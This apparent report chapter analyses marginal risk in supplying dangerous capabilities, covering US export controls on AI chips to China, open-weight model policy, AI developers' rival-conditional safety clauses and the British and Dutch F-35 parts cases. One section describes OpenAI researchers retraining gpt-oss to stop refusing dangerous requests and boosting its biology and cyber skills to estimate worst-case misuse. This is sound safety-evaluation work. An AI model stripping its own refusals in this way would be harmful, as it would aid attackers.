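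Marginal risk is the probability of harm if the supplier goes ahead, minus the probability if it refuses. The second probability is the baseline, and disputes about marginal risk are often disputes about which baseline to use. Suppose an attacker who gets a new AI model has a 10 per cent chance of success over the next year. (All the figures here are invented.)

| What the attacker would have without the new model | Chance of success without it | Marginal risk |
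|---|---|---|
| No AI model at all | 2% | 8 percentage points |
| The models already available | 9% | 1 point |
| Those models, plus an equal of the new one that a rival will release in six months | 9.5% | 0.5 points |

The first baseline measures what AI models have added in total, which might help a legislature decide whether to regulate all of them. It overstates the harm a single developer adds, because an attacker would still have the existing models if that developer refused to supply its own. The second comes closer to the effect of one developer's decision. The third is more accurate still if the rival keeps to its schedule, but it depends on a forecast that the developer has a reason to skew in its own favor. Two developers could each cite the other's plans and find a marginal risk near zero before either had released anything.

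A small marginal risk can mean a large expected harm. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its probability by half a percentage point adds 5,000 expected deaths.

The supplier also has to count only the benefit that supply adds. Availability elsewhere makes supply easier to justify only when misusers can use the alternative more easily than legitimate users can, as might be true of a black market that a hospital would avoid. In the 1,000-applicant example, the misuser does 400 units of harm. If that person had a 90 per cent chance of getting the same capability elsewhere, supply would add only 40 units of expected harm. The break-even probability would then rise from 0.25 per cent to 1/41, or 2.4 per cent, if legitimate applicants had no other supplier. If they could find one just as easily as the misuser, each would gain only 0.1 units from supply instead of 1, and the break-even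 probability would stay at 0.1/(0.1 + 40), or 0.25 per cent.

### Foreign availability in American export law

American export law has long contained a version of this rule. Congress's statement of policy in the U.S. Code accepts that when one country alone controls an item that is widely available abroad, the control is generally less effective. The detailed procedure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. Before it can recommend a finding of foreign availability, the evidence must meet four criteria:

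1. **Available in fact:** the destination country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
2. **Non-US source:** whoever supplies it is outside American jurisdiction.
3. **Comparable quality:** the foreign item matches the controlled one in key characteristics such as function, performance and service life.
4. **Sufficient quantity:** there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential.

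A company that is denied a licence on national security grounds has 90 days to claim foreign availability. It can submit catalogues, sales receipts, photographs or proof that a manufacturer exhibited the item at a trade fair. The Commerce Secretary should decide within four months of the start of the assessment. If the Secretary finds that the item is available abroad, he or she either approves the licence or removes the licence requirement, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. The Secretary will not approve a licence that would itself make the control ineffective, and BIS warns companies against using the procedure to supply a country bit by bit.

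An override lasts six months, or up to 18 months if talks are making progress. During that time, the government must negotiate with the source countries to cut off the foreign supply. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control for the destinations concerned. The procedure therefore lets the government try to change the baseline before accepting it.

These rules still refer to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and still list Estonia as a controlled country. They apply only to items that the government controls for national security. The limits on AI chips for China are classed under "regional stability" instead, so a chip company can't use this procedure to overturn them. Even so, the same reasoning has dominated the argument over those chips.

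### The dispute over AI chips for China

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Chinese companies could still at times buy weaker chips, such as the H20, a degraded version of Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 itself to approved customers in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

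The main argument for selling was that China already had an alternative. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump saw less security risk in the sales because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already offered systems with comparable performance. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) also warned that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own faster. On this view, refusing to sell reduces China's computing power now but increases how much it would have without American chips in later years.

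Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disputed the claim about Chinese supply on both quality and quantity. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and the gap would widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's published plans included nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had found that Huawei's best chip performed only 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200.

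McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate of completed chips. Even at that volume, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and this figure would fall to 2 per cent by 2027. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips at under 1 per cent of the capacity that its American competitors produce.

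The right comparison for marginal risk is between China with the sales and China without them. McGuire made this comparison as well as one with Nvidia's total output, which is the wrong measure because most of those chips would never go to China. By McGuire's account, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that is even roughly correct, Huawei's chips failed the test of sufficient quantity, at least for a control meant to slow Chinese AI development as a whole. They might still pass the test in the foreign availability rules, which concerns military needs, because an army could get priority over commercial users when supply is limited. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different purposes.

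McGuire's figures also weaken the Brookings argument in the short run. If Huawei's output is low because its manufacturers can't get advanced chipmaking equipment, more demand from Chinese customers won't raise that output much. In the longer run, a protected home market could still help pay for better equipment. Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* points out that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago, and argues that the controls have eroded the American lead they were supposed to preserve.

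### The 2026 chip rules

The government put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports to China, but now they would review applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. To qualify, an applicant must certify several things, including that:

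- exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped for use in the United States;
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no barred user will have remote access to them;
- the customer has physical security and procedures for screening its own users;
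- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment before export.

The 50 per cent cap is expressed in units in the preamble and in processing performance in the rule, but the two are equivalent for a single model of chip. The cap covers everything shipped since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 1 million to China. The cap therefore rises with American purchases, regardless of how many chips China can make. A cap based on marginal risk would have to depend on Chinese supply.

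The government's public reasons also mainly concerned benefits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, as expecting the sales to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Another section of the regulations, on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, does consider foreign supply. Officials review an application case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and needs no licence under that section. The exporter doesn't have to prove comparable quality or sufficient quantity, but this secures only a review, whereas a formal finding of foreign availability normally leads to approval.

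Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million applicants sought, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. By comparison, McGuire's middle estimate was that Huawei would make 1 million AI chips in 2026. At 60 per cent of an H100 each, they would equal about 600,000 H100s. If the approved chips were all H200s and all reached China, they would have more than doubled Huawei's expected supply.

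Not all of these chips reached China, partly because the Chinese government had its own restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s arrived only in August 2026, under case-by-case Chinese import licences, and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026).

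Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that within days of Trump's decision, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, already believed China was turning down the H200 in favour of its own chips. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". That explanation looks weaker now that China has limited imports of the H200, a much better chip. But the limits don't prove that Chinese chips are comparable, since a government may accept worse chips for some years to build an industry.

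Besides turning to Huawei, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. Refusing a sale achieves less when the customer can rent the chip instead. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad need a licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

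In November BIS went further with a rule on sales to data centres run by outside companies. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Like the negotiations that must follow a presidential override, these measures are meant to remove the alternative that would make refusal pointless.

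### Marginal risk and open weights

AI developers took up the idea of marginal risk in the debate over open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess how much misuse such models add to what people could do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, lists its six steps. Tailored phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, can serve as an illustration:

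1. Specify the threat. Which criminals would send the emails, and to whom?
2. Analyse the existing risk without open models. How many people do criminals already deceive with templates and closed models?
3. Analyse the existing defences, such as spam filters and staff training.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. Do criminals with open weights deceive more people?
5. Analyse how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Could email providers adapt their filters?
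6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps on defences matter because extra ability doesn't always lead to extra harm. A model may write much better phishing emails, but this matters little if filters block them because of the sender's address. Assessing only the quality of the emails would then overstate the marginal risk, although ignoring how many emails a model can write might understate it.

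Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, including for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that some studies disagreed because they covered different steps of the framework or made different assumptions. Researchers can use the framework to decide what evidence to collect, but it doesn't cover what a developer should do if that evidence is never found.

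In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being, collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act. This approach makes sense for models that are only slightly more capable than earlier ones, but it is riskier if capabilities jump between releases.

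American policy has generally favoured open weights since then. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open ones, because controlling them would achieve little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open models.

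The H200 rule contains an odd exception to this policy. If a Chinese buyer rents out computing power on its licensed chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer and its customers won't, without BIS's agreement, pass on model weights trained on those chips to users not named in the licence. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing such weights.

### OpenAI's test before it released gpt-oss

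In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with the larger of the two models. Users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the researchers did this themselves. They then trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they used tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity they used hacking exercises.

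They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas, and found that it did worse. They also compared it with open models already available to download, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, all from Chinese companies. In biology the retrained gpt-oss was slightly ahead on some tests, but at least one existing open model usually came close to it. The researchers concluded that release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do, and OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing the model.

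Only the second comparison measures marginal risk. The first tests the model against a fixed limit, so its result would have been the same if no other company had published any weights. Using both is safer than using marginal risk alone, because a developer that compares its model only with other open models could justify releasing a very dangerous one if an equally dangerous one were already available.

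The researchers also gave gpt-oss extra training for dangerous tasks but mostly tested the other open models as released. If the others would have improved as much with the same training, the true marginal risk was smaller than the results suggest. The worst-case estimate is less certain because it depends on how well OpenAI's researchers could train the model in 2025.

### Clauses on other developers' models

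Several AI developers have written policies that let them take account of what their rivals do. The policies differ mainly in what a developer must prove before relaxing its own safeguards, and in how far it may relax them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed conditions. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition stops OpenAI from matching a careless rival, but its safeguards could still end up only slightly better than those of the worst developer in the field.

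Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to remain safer than the other developer.

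A February 2026 revision of the policy made Anthropic's commitments depend much more on other developers. Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and it dropped its general promise to hold back models whenever safeguards fell short. It still committed to delaying development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A comparable rival can therefore be enough to release Anthropic from that commitment.

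Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser than OpenAI's. It describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations "adopt similar protocols". The argument is that protecting one company's weights does little good if thieves can take equally dangerous weights from another. This is a reason to want common standards, but the clause doesn't specify how many others must fall short, or require the company to announce when it relaxes its measures.

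Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 builds the comparison into its definition of danger. It considers only catastrophic outcomes that are "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause them at the same scale and cost with existing tools. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome if it could not mitigate the risk. It would also withhold a model that gave significant uplift towards one, even if the model was not sufficient by itself. But once another company's model had made an attack possible, a second model that did the same would arguably no longer be unique. The risk would then fall outside the definition, so Meta would not have to invoke an exception or announce anything.

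Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory may do less testing, and may leave out independent external evaluators, if its model counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with a reference model. The reference model must itself have acceptable risks, so a company can't use a rival's unsafe model as the baseline. The signatory also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design and safeguards, which it will usually have for its own earlier models but seldom for a competitor's closed model.

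## Whether benefits may outweigh a clear risk: the F-35 spare parts cases

Under British and EU export criteria, a government that finds a clear risk of serious misuse must refuse the licence. In 2024 the British government found such a risk in arming Israel for the war in Gaza, but kept supplying parts for the F-35 fighter jet because ministers thought that stopping would do more damage. The Dutch government had by then stopped sending F-35 parts to Israel under a court order, and the Dutch Supreme Court later held that once a minister finds a clear risk, other reasons cannot justify the export. Both countries supply parts for the same aircraft, so their cases are a good test of whether governments should weigh a clear risk against other considerations or always refuse the export.

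### The Global Spares Pool

Eight partner nations build and maintain the F-35: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. Israel is among a dozen other countries that buy the aircraft through American military sales. British companies are the largest source of parts after American ones, and the only source of many critical parts, according to the High Court judges who heard the British case (Males and Steyn, 2025).

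Some parts go from Britain to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, where the manufacturers know which country will receive each finished jet. Others go into the Global Spares Pool, a shared stock owned by the US government and used to repair jets already in service. When a British company sends a part to the pool, officials generally can't tell whether it will go into a Norwegian jet or an Israeli one, because no country has claimed it yet. Any new F-35 for Israel will contain British parts, but a spare that Israel draws from the pool may or may not be British.

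This ignorance is temporary, since somebody must eventually assign each part to a country. Al-Haq, the Palestinian human rights organisation that brought the case, argued that Britain could tell the pool's operators not to send British parts to Israel. Much of the dispute was about whether Britain had the power to give that instruction.

### The British exemption

Until July 2024, British officials believed that Israel was committed to complying with humanitarian law. They changed their minds mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. In August the Foreign Secretary advised that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in Gaza to commit or facilitate serious violations. He called this "the only conclusion available to him".

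On 2 September 2024 the government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel. The suspended licences covered items that Israel might use in Gaza. Ministers kept the rest, including those for trainer aircraft and air defence components, because the clear-risk test did not require their suspension.

F-35 parts did meet the test. The government stopped exports of the parts it could identify as going to Israel, but exempted the others. The Defence Secretary had advised that Britain could not cut off Israel alone without affecting the whole programme, and that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security". NATO relies heavily on F-35s to deter Russia. The Defence Secretary warned that with too few of them, NATO would struggle to control the air in a war, and the fighting on land would last longer and kill many more people.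 Ministers therefore weighed the risk against the security of Britain and its allies, not against income from exports.

Officials gave the business secretary, who decides on licences, a choice between applying the export criteria to F-35 parts and departing from them. Departing was possible because the 2021 statement that introduced the criteria lets ministers take "specific measures" in specific cases if they announce them to Parliament. So the British criteria don't let benefits outweigh a clear risk, but ministers can set the criteria aside if they choose and then weigh the two. Announcing the exception makes it visible, which is better than quietly deciding that the risk isn't clear after all.

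### Setting the criteria aside

Al-Haq argued that the government had departed only from the clear-risk criterion and still claimed to follow the one that forbids licences that would breach Britain's treaty obligations. On 30 June 2025 Males and Steyn rejected this distinction as unrealistic and found that the government had taken the whole decision outside the criteria.

Because the government had set the export criteria aside, the court had no policy to enforce. The criteria had been Al-Haq's best way of bringing the Arms Trade Treaty into the case, since an English court can't normally apply a treaty that Parliament has not written into domestic law. The judges gave two further reasons for not applying the treaty. Under the British constitution, a decision so important to defence belongs to ministers. And even if the criteria had applied, the court would have asked only whether the government's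 view of international law was tenable, not whether it was correct.

The British courts therefore did not rule on whether the exports complied with the treaty. Males and Steyn set out both sides' readings of Article 7 without choosing between them. The government argued that the article allows an exporter to weigh good consequences against bad ones, and that an immediate danger to peace and security outweighed the possibility that Israel would misuse British parts. Al-Haq argued that the article forbids any transfer that is more likely than not to result in serious violations.

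The government thus relied on both a fixed rule and balancing. It treated its own clear-risk criterion as a rule it could depart from only by making an exception, but it read the treaty as needing no exception because balancing was already part of the treaty's test.

### Whether Britain had a middle option

Weighing benefits against risks is reliable only if the realistic options are all considered. If Britain could have kept its parts out of Israeli jets while supplying everyone else, neither rule would have supported the exemption, because Britain could have reduced the risk with less disruption than a full suspension.

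The government's main witness was Keith Bethell, a retired air vice-marshal and senior defence official. He said the partners had designed the programme so that none of them could change its organisation alone. Britain couldn't instruct the assembly plants or warehouses to keep British parts out of Israeli aircraft, because that would need consensus. Tim Buley, one of the security-cleared lawyers who could test the secret evidence in Al-Haq's interest, accepted that the partners' agreement gave Britain no power to do this by itself.

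Al-Haq's fallback argument was that Britain should have tried harder to persuade the other partners. British officials had held informal talks with the programme's joint office since early 2024. Males and Steyn read secret evidence about these talks and agreed with the government that there was no realistic prospect of persuading every partner. They said this left the business secretary with a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the programme.

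Galina Cornelisse, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reads the same facts differently. In Verfassungsblog's *On the “Whims of Foreign Courts”* (2025), she argues that excluding Israel was practically possible but that some partners, above all the United States, did not want it. This is fair, since the obstacle was an agreement between governments and not a physical feature of the pool. Still, if the other partners would not accept a British condition, Britain could not make them honour it. The agreement explains why there was no middle option in September 2024, but it is a weaker excuse for having joined a programme that left Britain no way to apply its own export rules.

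### The danger in Gaza with and without British parts

Al-Haq also argued that Parliament could not have meant ministers to use their licensing powers in ways that might facilitate serious crimes. It relied on an earlier case in which a court let officials withhold a birth certificate from a man who had killed two people, in case he used it to find and harm his birth mother. Males and Steyn replied that disclosure would have created the danger to the mother, whereas the exemption did not create the grave risk to life in Gaza and stopping the supply of British parts would not remove it.

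This is true, but it doesn't show that the parts made no difference. A supplier can add to a danger it did not create, so refusing to supply can reduce the danger without removing it. The judges didn't estimate how much less dangerous Gaza would have been without British parts, and they didn't need to for the legal point they were deciding.

The government's own case also makes it hard to treat a halt's effect on Israel as trivial. If British companies are the only source of parts without which the jets cannot fly, a halt would eventually ground Israeli F-35s along with everyone else's. A halt that did more damage to the programme would probably also affect Israel more. The government can reply that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war. Israel might also have been able to draw on existing stocks for some time, especially if the United States gave it priority. Both points matter,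 but the public evidence doesn't include the figures needed to settle them.

### Weighing without grading the harm

Al-Haq accepted that the security of Britain and its allies could be a good reason to depart from the criteria, but it complained that the government had examined only one side in detail. Ministers had advice on how leaving the programme would affect NATO, but beyond the finding of a clear risk, nobody had assessed how likely or how serious Israel's violations might be.

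Males and Steyn confirmed that even the secret evidence contained no such grading, but held that the process was still rational. The government had already reached the very serious conclusion that Israel was not committed to humanitarian law in its conduct of the war as a whole. It also believed that the risks of leaving the programme "dramatically outweighed" the risks of supplying some parts indirectly. The judges held that the business secretary could rationally think that further grading could not have closed such a large gap.

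The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. In *Al-Haq v SSBT*, Dingemans (2025) wrote that the process could be rational without grading because a minister could think the need to supply the pool "would always outweigh" any risks on the other side. Yet the same judgment quotes Lady Justice Andrews, who had considered the papers that summer, as saying the government did not claim that the risks of suspension could never be outweighed. In her version, the answer was simply obvious "as matters stood".

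On Andrews's explanation, ministers were weighing the benefits against the risk, so sufficiently bad news from Gaza would require them to weigh again, whereas on the other explanation no news could make a difference. Both judges had to decide only whether a reasonable minister could adopt the process ministers used, not which attitude ministers ought to have. That test is much easier to pass than a test of whether ministers got the balance right.

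### The Dutch ban

The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for F-35 parts, which supplied Israel among other countries. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders explain in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* that a 2016 general licence with no end date covered these deliveries, so individual shipments didn't need separate licences. After the war began in October 2023, the trade minister reviewed the licence and let the exports continue.

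Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued the state and lost at first. On 12 February 2024, however, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft to commit serious violations, and gave the state seven days to stop exporting F-35 parts whose final destination was Israel. The minister amended the licence accordingly and appealed.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) ruled on 3 October 2025. It held that:

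- the minister may reassess an existing licence when circumstances change, but has no duty to do so;
- a minister who does reassess a licence must apply the clear-risk test, and may no longer allow its use if the risk is clear;
- the appeal court should not have decided for itself whether the risk was clear, so the minister had to reassess the licence within six weeks.

The ban remained in force in the meantime. The minister then kept it, as PAX's *Crucial victory* reports.

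Pijnenburg and her colleagues conclude from the second part of the ruling that once the minister finds a clear risk, there is no discretion to let the exports continue on other grounds, such as their benefits. The outcome differs from Britain's mainly because a Dutch decree brings the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's common position on arms exports into domestic law, so the minister could not depart from the criteria by making an announcement to parliament.

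Under the first part of the ruling, a minister who suspects that the risk has become clear can avoid a binding answer by not reassessing the licence. The Supreme Court's independent legal adviser had argued that new evidence of a clear risk creates a duty to reassess. In Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025), Joop Voetelink and Marten Zwanenburg also think that interpreting the rules by their purpose could have led to a different result. A duty to reassess would have been a better rule for a licence with no end date, because a threshold that applies only at the start gives little protection if the recipient later changes.

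Voetelink and Zwanenburg support the court's restraint on the third point. A government may hold secret information that it can't fully share with judges, and it answers to parliament for its foreign policy. But restraint also makes the fixed rule easier to avoid, because a minister can find that the risk isn't clear, and a court will overturn that finding only if no reasonable minister could have made it.

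### Indirect exports from both countries

In the British case, Al-Haq cited the Dutch ban as proof that a partner could keep its parts from Israel without leaving the programme. The judges, Males and Steyn, disagreed, concluding that the Netherlands seemed to restrict indirect exports no more than Britain did. According to the evidence before them, the Dutch government had excluded Israel as a direct destination but treated the United States as the end user of parts that went into production there. A Dutch court had refused to restrict parts going to other countries that might send them on to Israel, and an appeal was pending.

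*Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (Joop, March 2024) relayed a report by the broadcaster NOS, based on secret documents. According to NOS, the Dutch defence ministry had also asked for diplomats to consider how deliveries to Israel could continue from other countries. Joop is an opinion site, and its account doesn't establish whether anyone carried out such a plan.

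| | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of finding a clear risk | Ministers must refuse, unless they announce an exception | The minister must refuse |
| F-35 parts known to be going to Israel | Stopped in September 2024 | Stopped in February 2024 |
| F-35 parts that may reach Israel through other countries | Allowed | Allowed, as of mid-2025 |

The two governments' legal positions differed much more than their shipments did. The Dutch case is also weak evidence of whether a government would keep to a fixed rule if doing so had very serious consequences. The Netherlands could obey its courts and remain in the programme because its government read the order as not covering parts that travelled through the United States. The Dutch government therefore never faced the choice that the British government said it had to make.

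Cornelisse argues that it should have. EU rules require governments to have reliable knowledge of where exported arms will be used, and to consider whether a product made from parts they export could go to an undesirable user. If these rules cover F-35 parts sent to American factories, as Cornelisse thinks, the Netherlands and Denmark were breaking them. Applying a fixed line consistently would then have forced both countries to choose between their export law and the F-35 programme.

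### New restrictions in 2026

Britain added a second test on 8 September 2026, alongside wider sanctions over Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, which the government now regards as unlawful. Under what ministers called a "double lock", Britain would keep the existing suspensions and also refuse exports that materially contribute to the occupation. The foreign office minister Stephen Doughty confirmed in a written answer of 13 October that this applies to all licences for exports to Israel, including those for parts to be built into other products (UK Parliament, *Israel*, 2026).

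The new test has not ended the F-35 exemption. Prinsley (2026), in *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*, reports that Doughty was still defending it in late September, arguing that withdrawing British spares could have very serious implications for the whole programme. By then the government had suspended or refused over 80 licences, including the original 30 or so and more than 50 later refusals. Prager (2026), in *UK's new Israel sanctions haven't suspended any weapons transfers*, cites a report that the September measures had not yet led to any further suspensions. The two accounts are compatible because most of the 80 were refusals of new applications under the older policy.

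Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, has revived the idea of a middle option. She wants Britain to mark its boxes of parts "not to be used in Israel", and says the Dutch already do this. Her claim about the Dutch is hard to reconcile with the evidence in the 2025 judgment that they did not restrict indirect exports, unless their practice has since changed. A label would achieve little if the American owners of the parts were free to ignore it. But it would be easy to try, and the partners' actual response would be better evidence than a prediction of it.

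### Whether the balance could ever tip

Critics of the exemption say the government did not really weigh the harm of supplying the parts against the benefits. GLAN, the legal group that worked with Al-Haq on the case, says in *Court of Appeal refuses permission to challenge decision* (2025) that the court confirmed there was no red line Israel could cross that would have stopped the supply. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT, 2025) adds that the government has refused to name an upper limit on the crimes it would tolerate. If no amount of harm could change the decision, the government is applying a fixed rule in favour of supply.

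The government replies that its critics have misdescribed the choice. Since it had stopped direct exports to Israel, it was deciding whether to leave a programme that it considered vital to the defence of Europe, not whether to arm Israel. On its account, the programme's importance explains why the decision was the same for every plausible estimate of the harm from staying in.

Invented figures help to separate these positions. Suppose that leaving the programme would do at least 10,000 units of damage to allied security. If officials have good reason to think that leaving would prevent at most 2,000 units of harm in Gaza, they can decide without grading that harm as 500 or 1,500. They are still balancing, because a figure of 12,000 would have changed their minds. But if the harm prevented could be anywhere from 500 to 30,000 units, they have to grade it to know whether it exceeds the damage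 to allied security.

So a government may skip the grading only if it has some ceiling on the harm. The British government never published one. It may have relied on an unstated ceiling, since officials had concluded in July 2024 that Israel did not have genocidal intent and was not deliberately targeting civilian women or children. In that case, the exemption depended on those conclusions, and ministers should weigh the benefits against the harm again if the conclusions no longer hold. The critics are wrong to treat a very lopsided balance as no balance, but they are right that outsiders can't tell the two apart unless the government says what would change its mind.

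Three facts would do most to show whether the exemption was justified as an act of balancing:

1. **What the other partners would accept.** If they would have agreed to exclude Israel, or tolerated a British restriction, the government was wrong about its options. The best evidence is secret, and the known talks were informal.
2. **How quickly a British withdrawal would ground allied jets.** A pause that the programme could absorb for six months would cost far less than one that stopped flights within weeks. CAAT complains that the public evidence gave almost no detail on this, though the judges saw more in private.
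3. **How much Israel's F-35 operations in Gaza depended on British spares.** This requires figures for the parts Israel drew from the pool, its existing stocks and its other aircraft. British licensing data are of limited use, because much of the F-35 trade runs under open licences, which have no fixed value.

To someone who applies the clear-risk test as a fixed line, none of these facts would matter, because the Foreign Secretary's finding was enough to require refusal, however harmful the consequences. Cornelisse reads the treaty similarly, arguing from its drafting history that "overriding" means overwhelmingly probable and rules out weighing the risk against benefits. But the drafters replaced "substantial risk" with a vaguer phrase partly because some governments wanted discretion, so the history doesn't clearly favour her reading.

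A fixed rule would have protected people in Gaza from a minister who gave their safety too little weight. It would also have required Britain to leave the programme even if leaving saved very few of them and seriously weakened Europe's defences. A government that wants to keep an exception for such cases could reduce the risk of abuse by setting conditions in advance: a published estimate of the harm on both sides, an independent check of any secret evidence, and a date on which the exception ends unless ministers justify it again. Courts examined the secret evidence for the British exemption, but only to judge whether the decision was rational, and the exemption had no published estimate of harm or end date.

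## What can be known of a recipient's intent

The British government could find a clear risk in arming Israel because it was judging a known army at war. Most suppliers know much less about their customers. They have to start with the base rate at which similar recipients misuse the capability, then adjust it for whatever they can learn about the applicant.

### How far forecasts of attack differ

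Base rates are hardest to estimate for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and the worst ones have never happened. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite counts of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Many such incidents are hoaxes or threats. The 24 crimes killed one person. Of the 42 terrorist incidents, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anybody, with five deaths in the United States. Nobody can use this record to calculate the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people.

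Researchers therefore ask experts. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), security specialists put the chance of a biological attack within ten years at 32.6 per cent on average, or about 4 per cent a year if the risk is constant. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. Their answers often converge, but in this study the experts still disagreed widely about how likely a large attack was.

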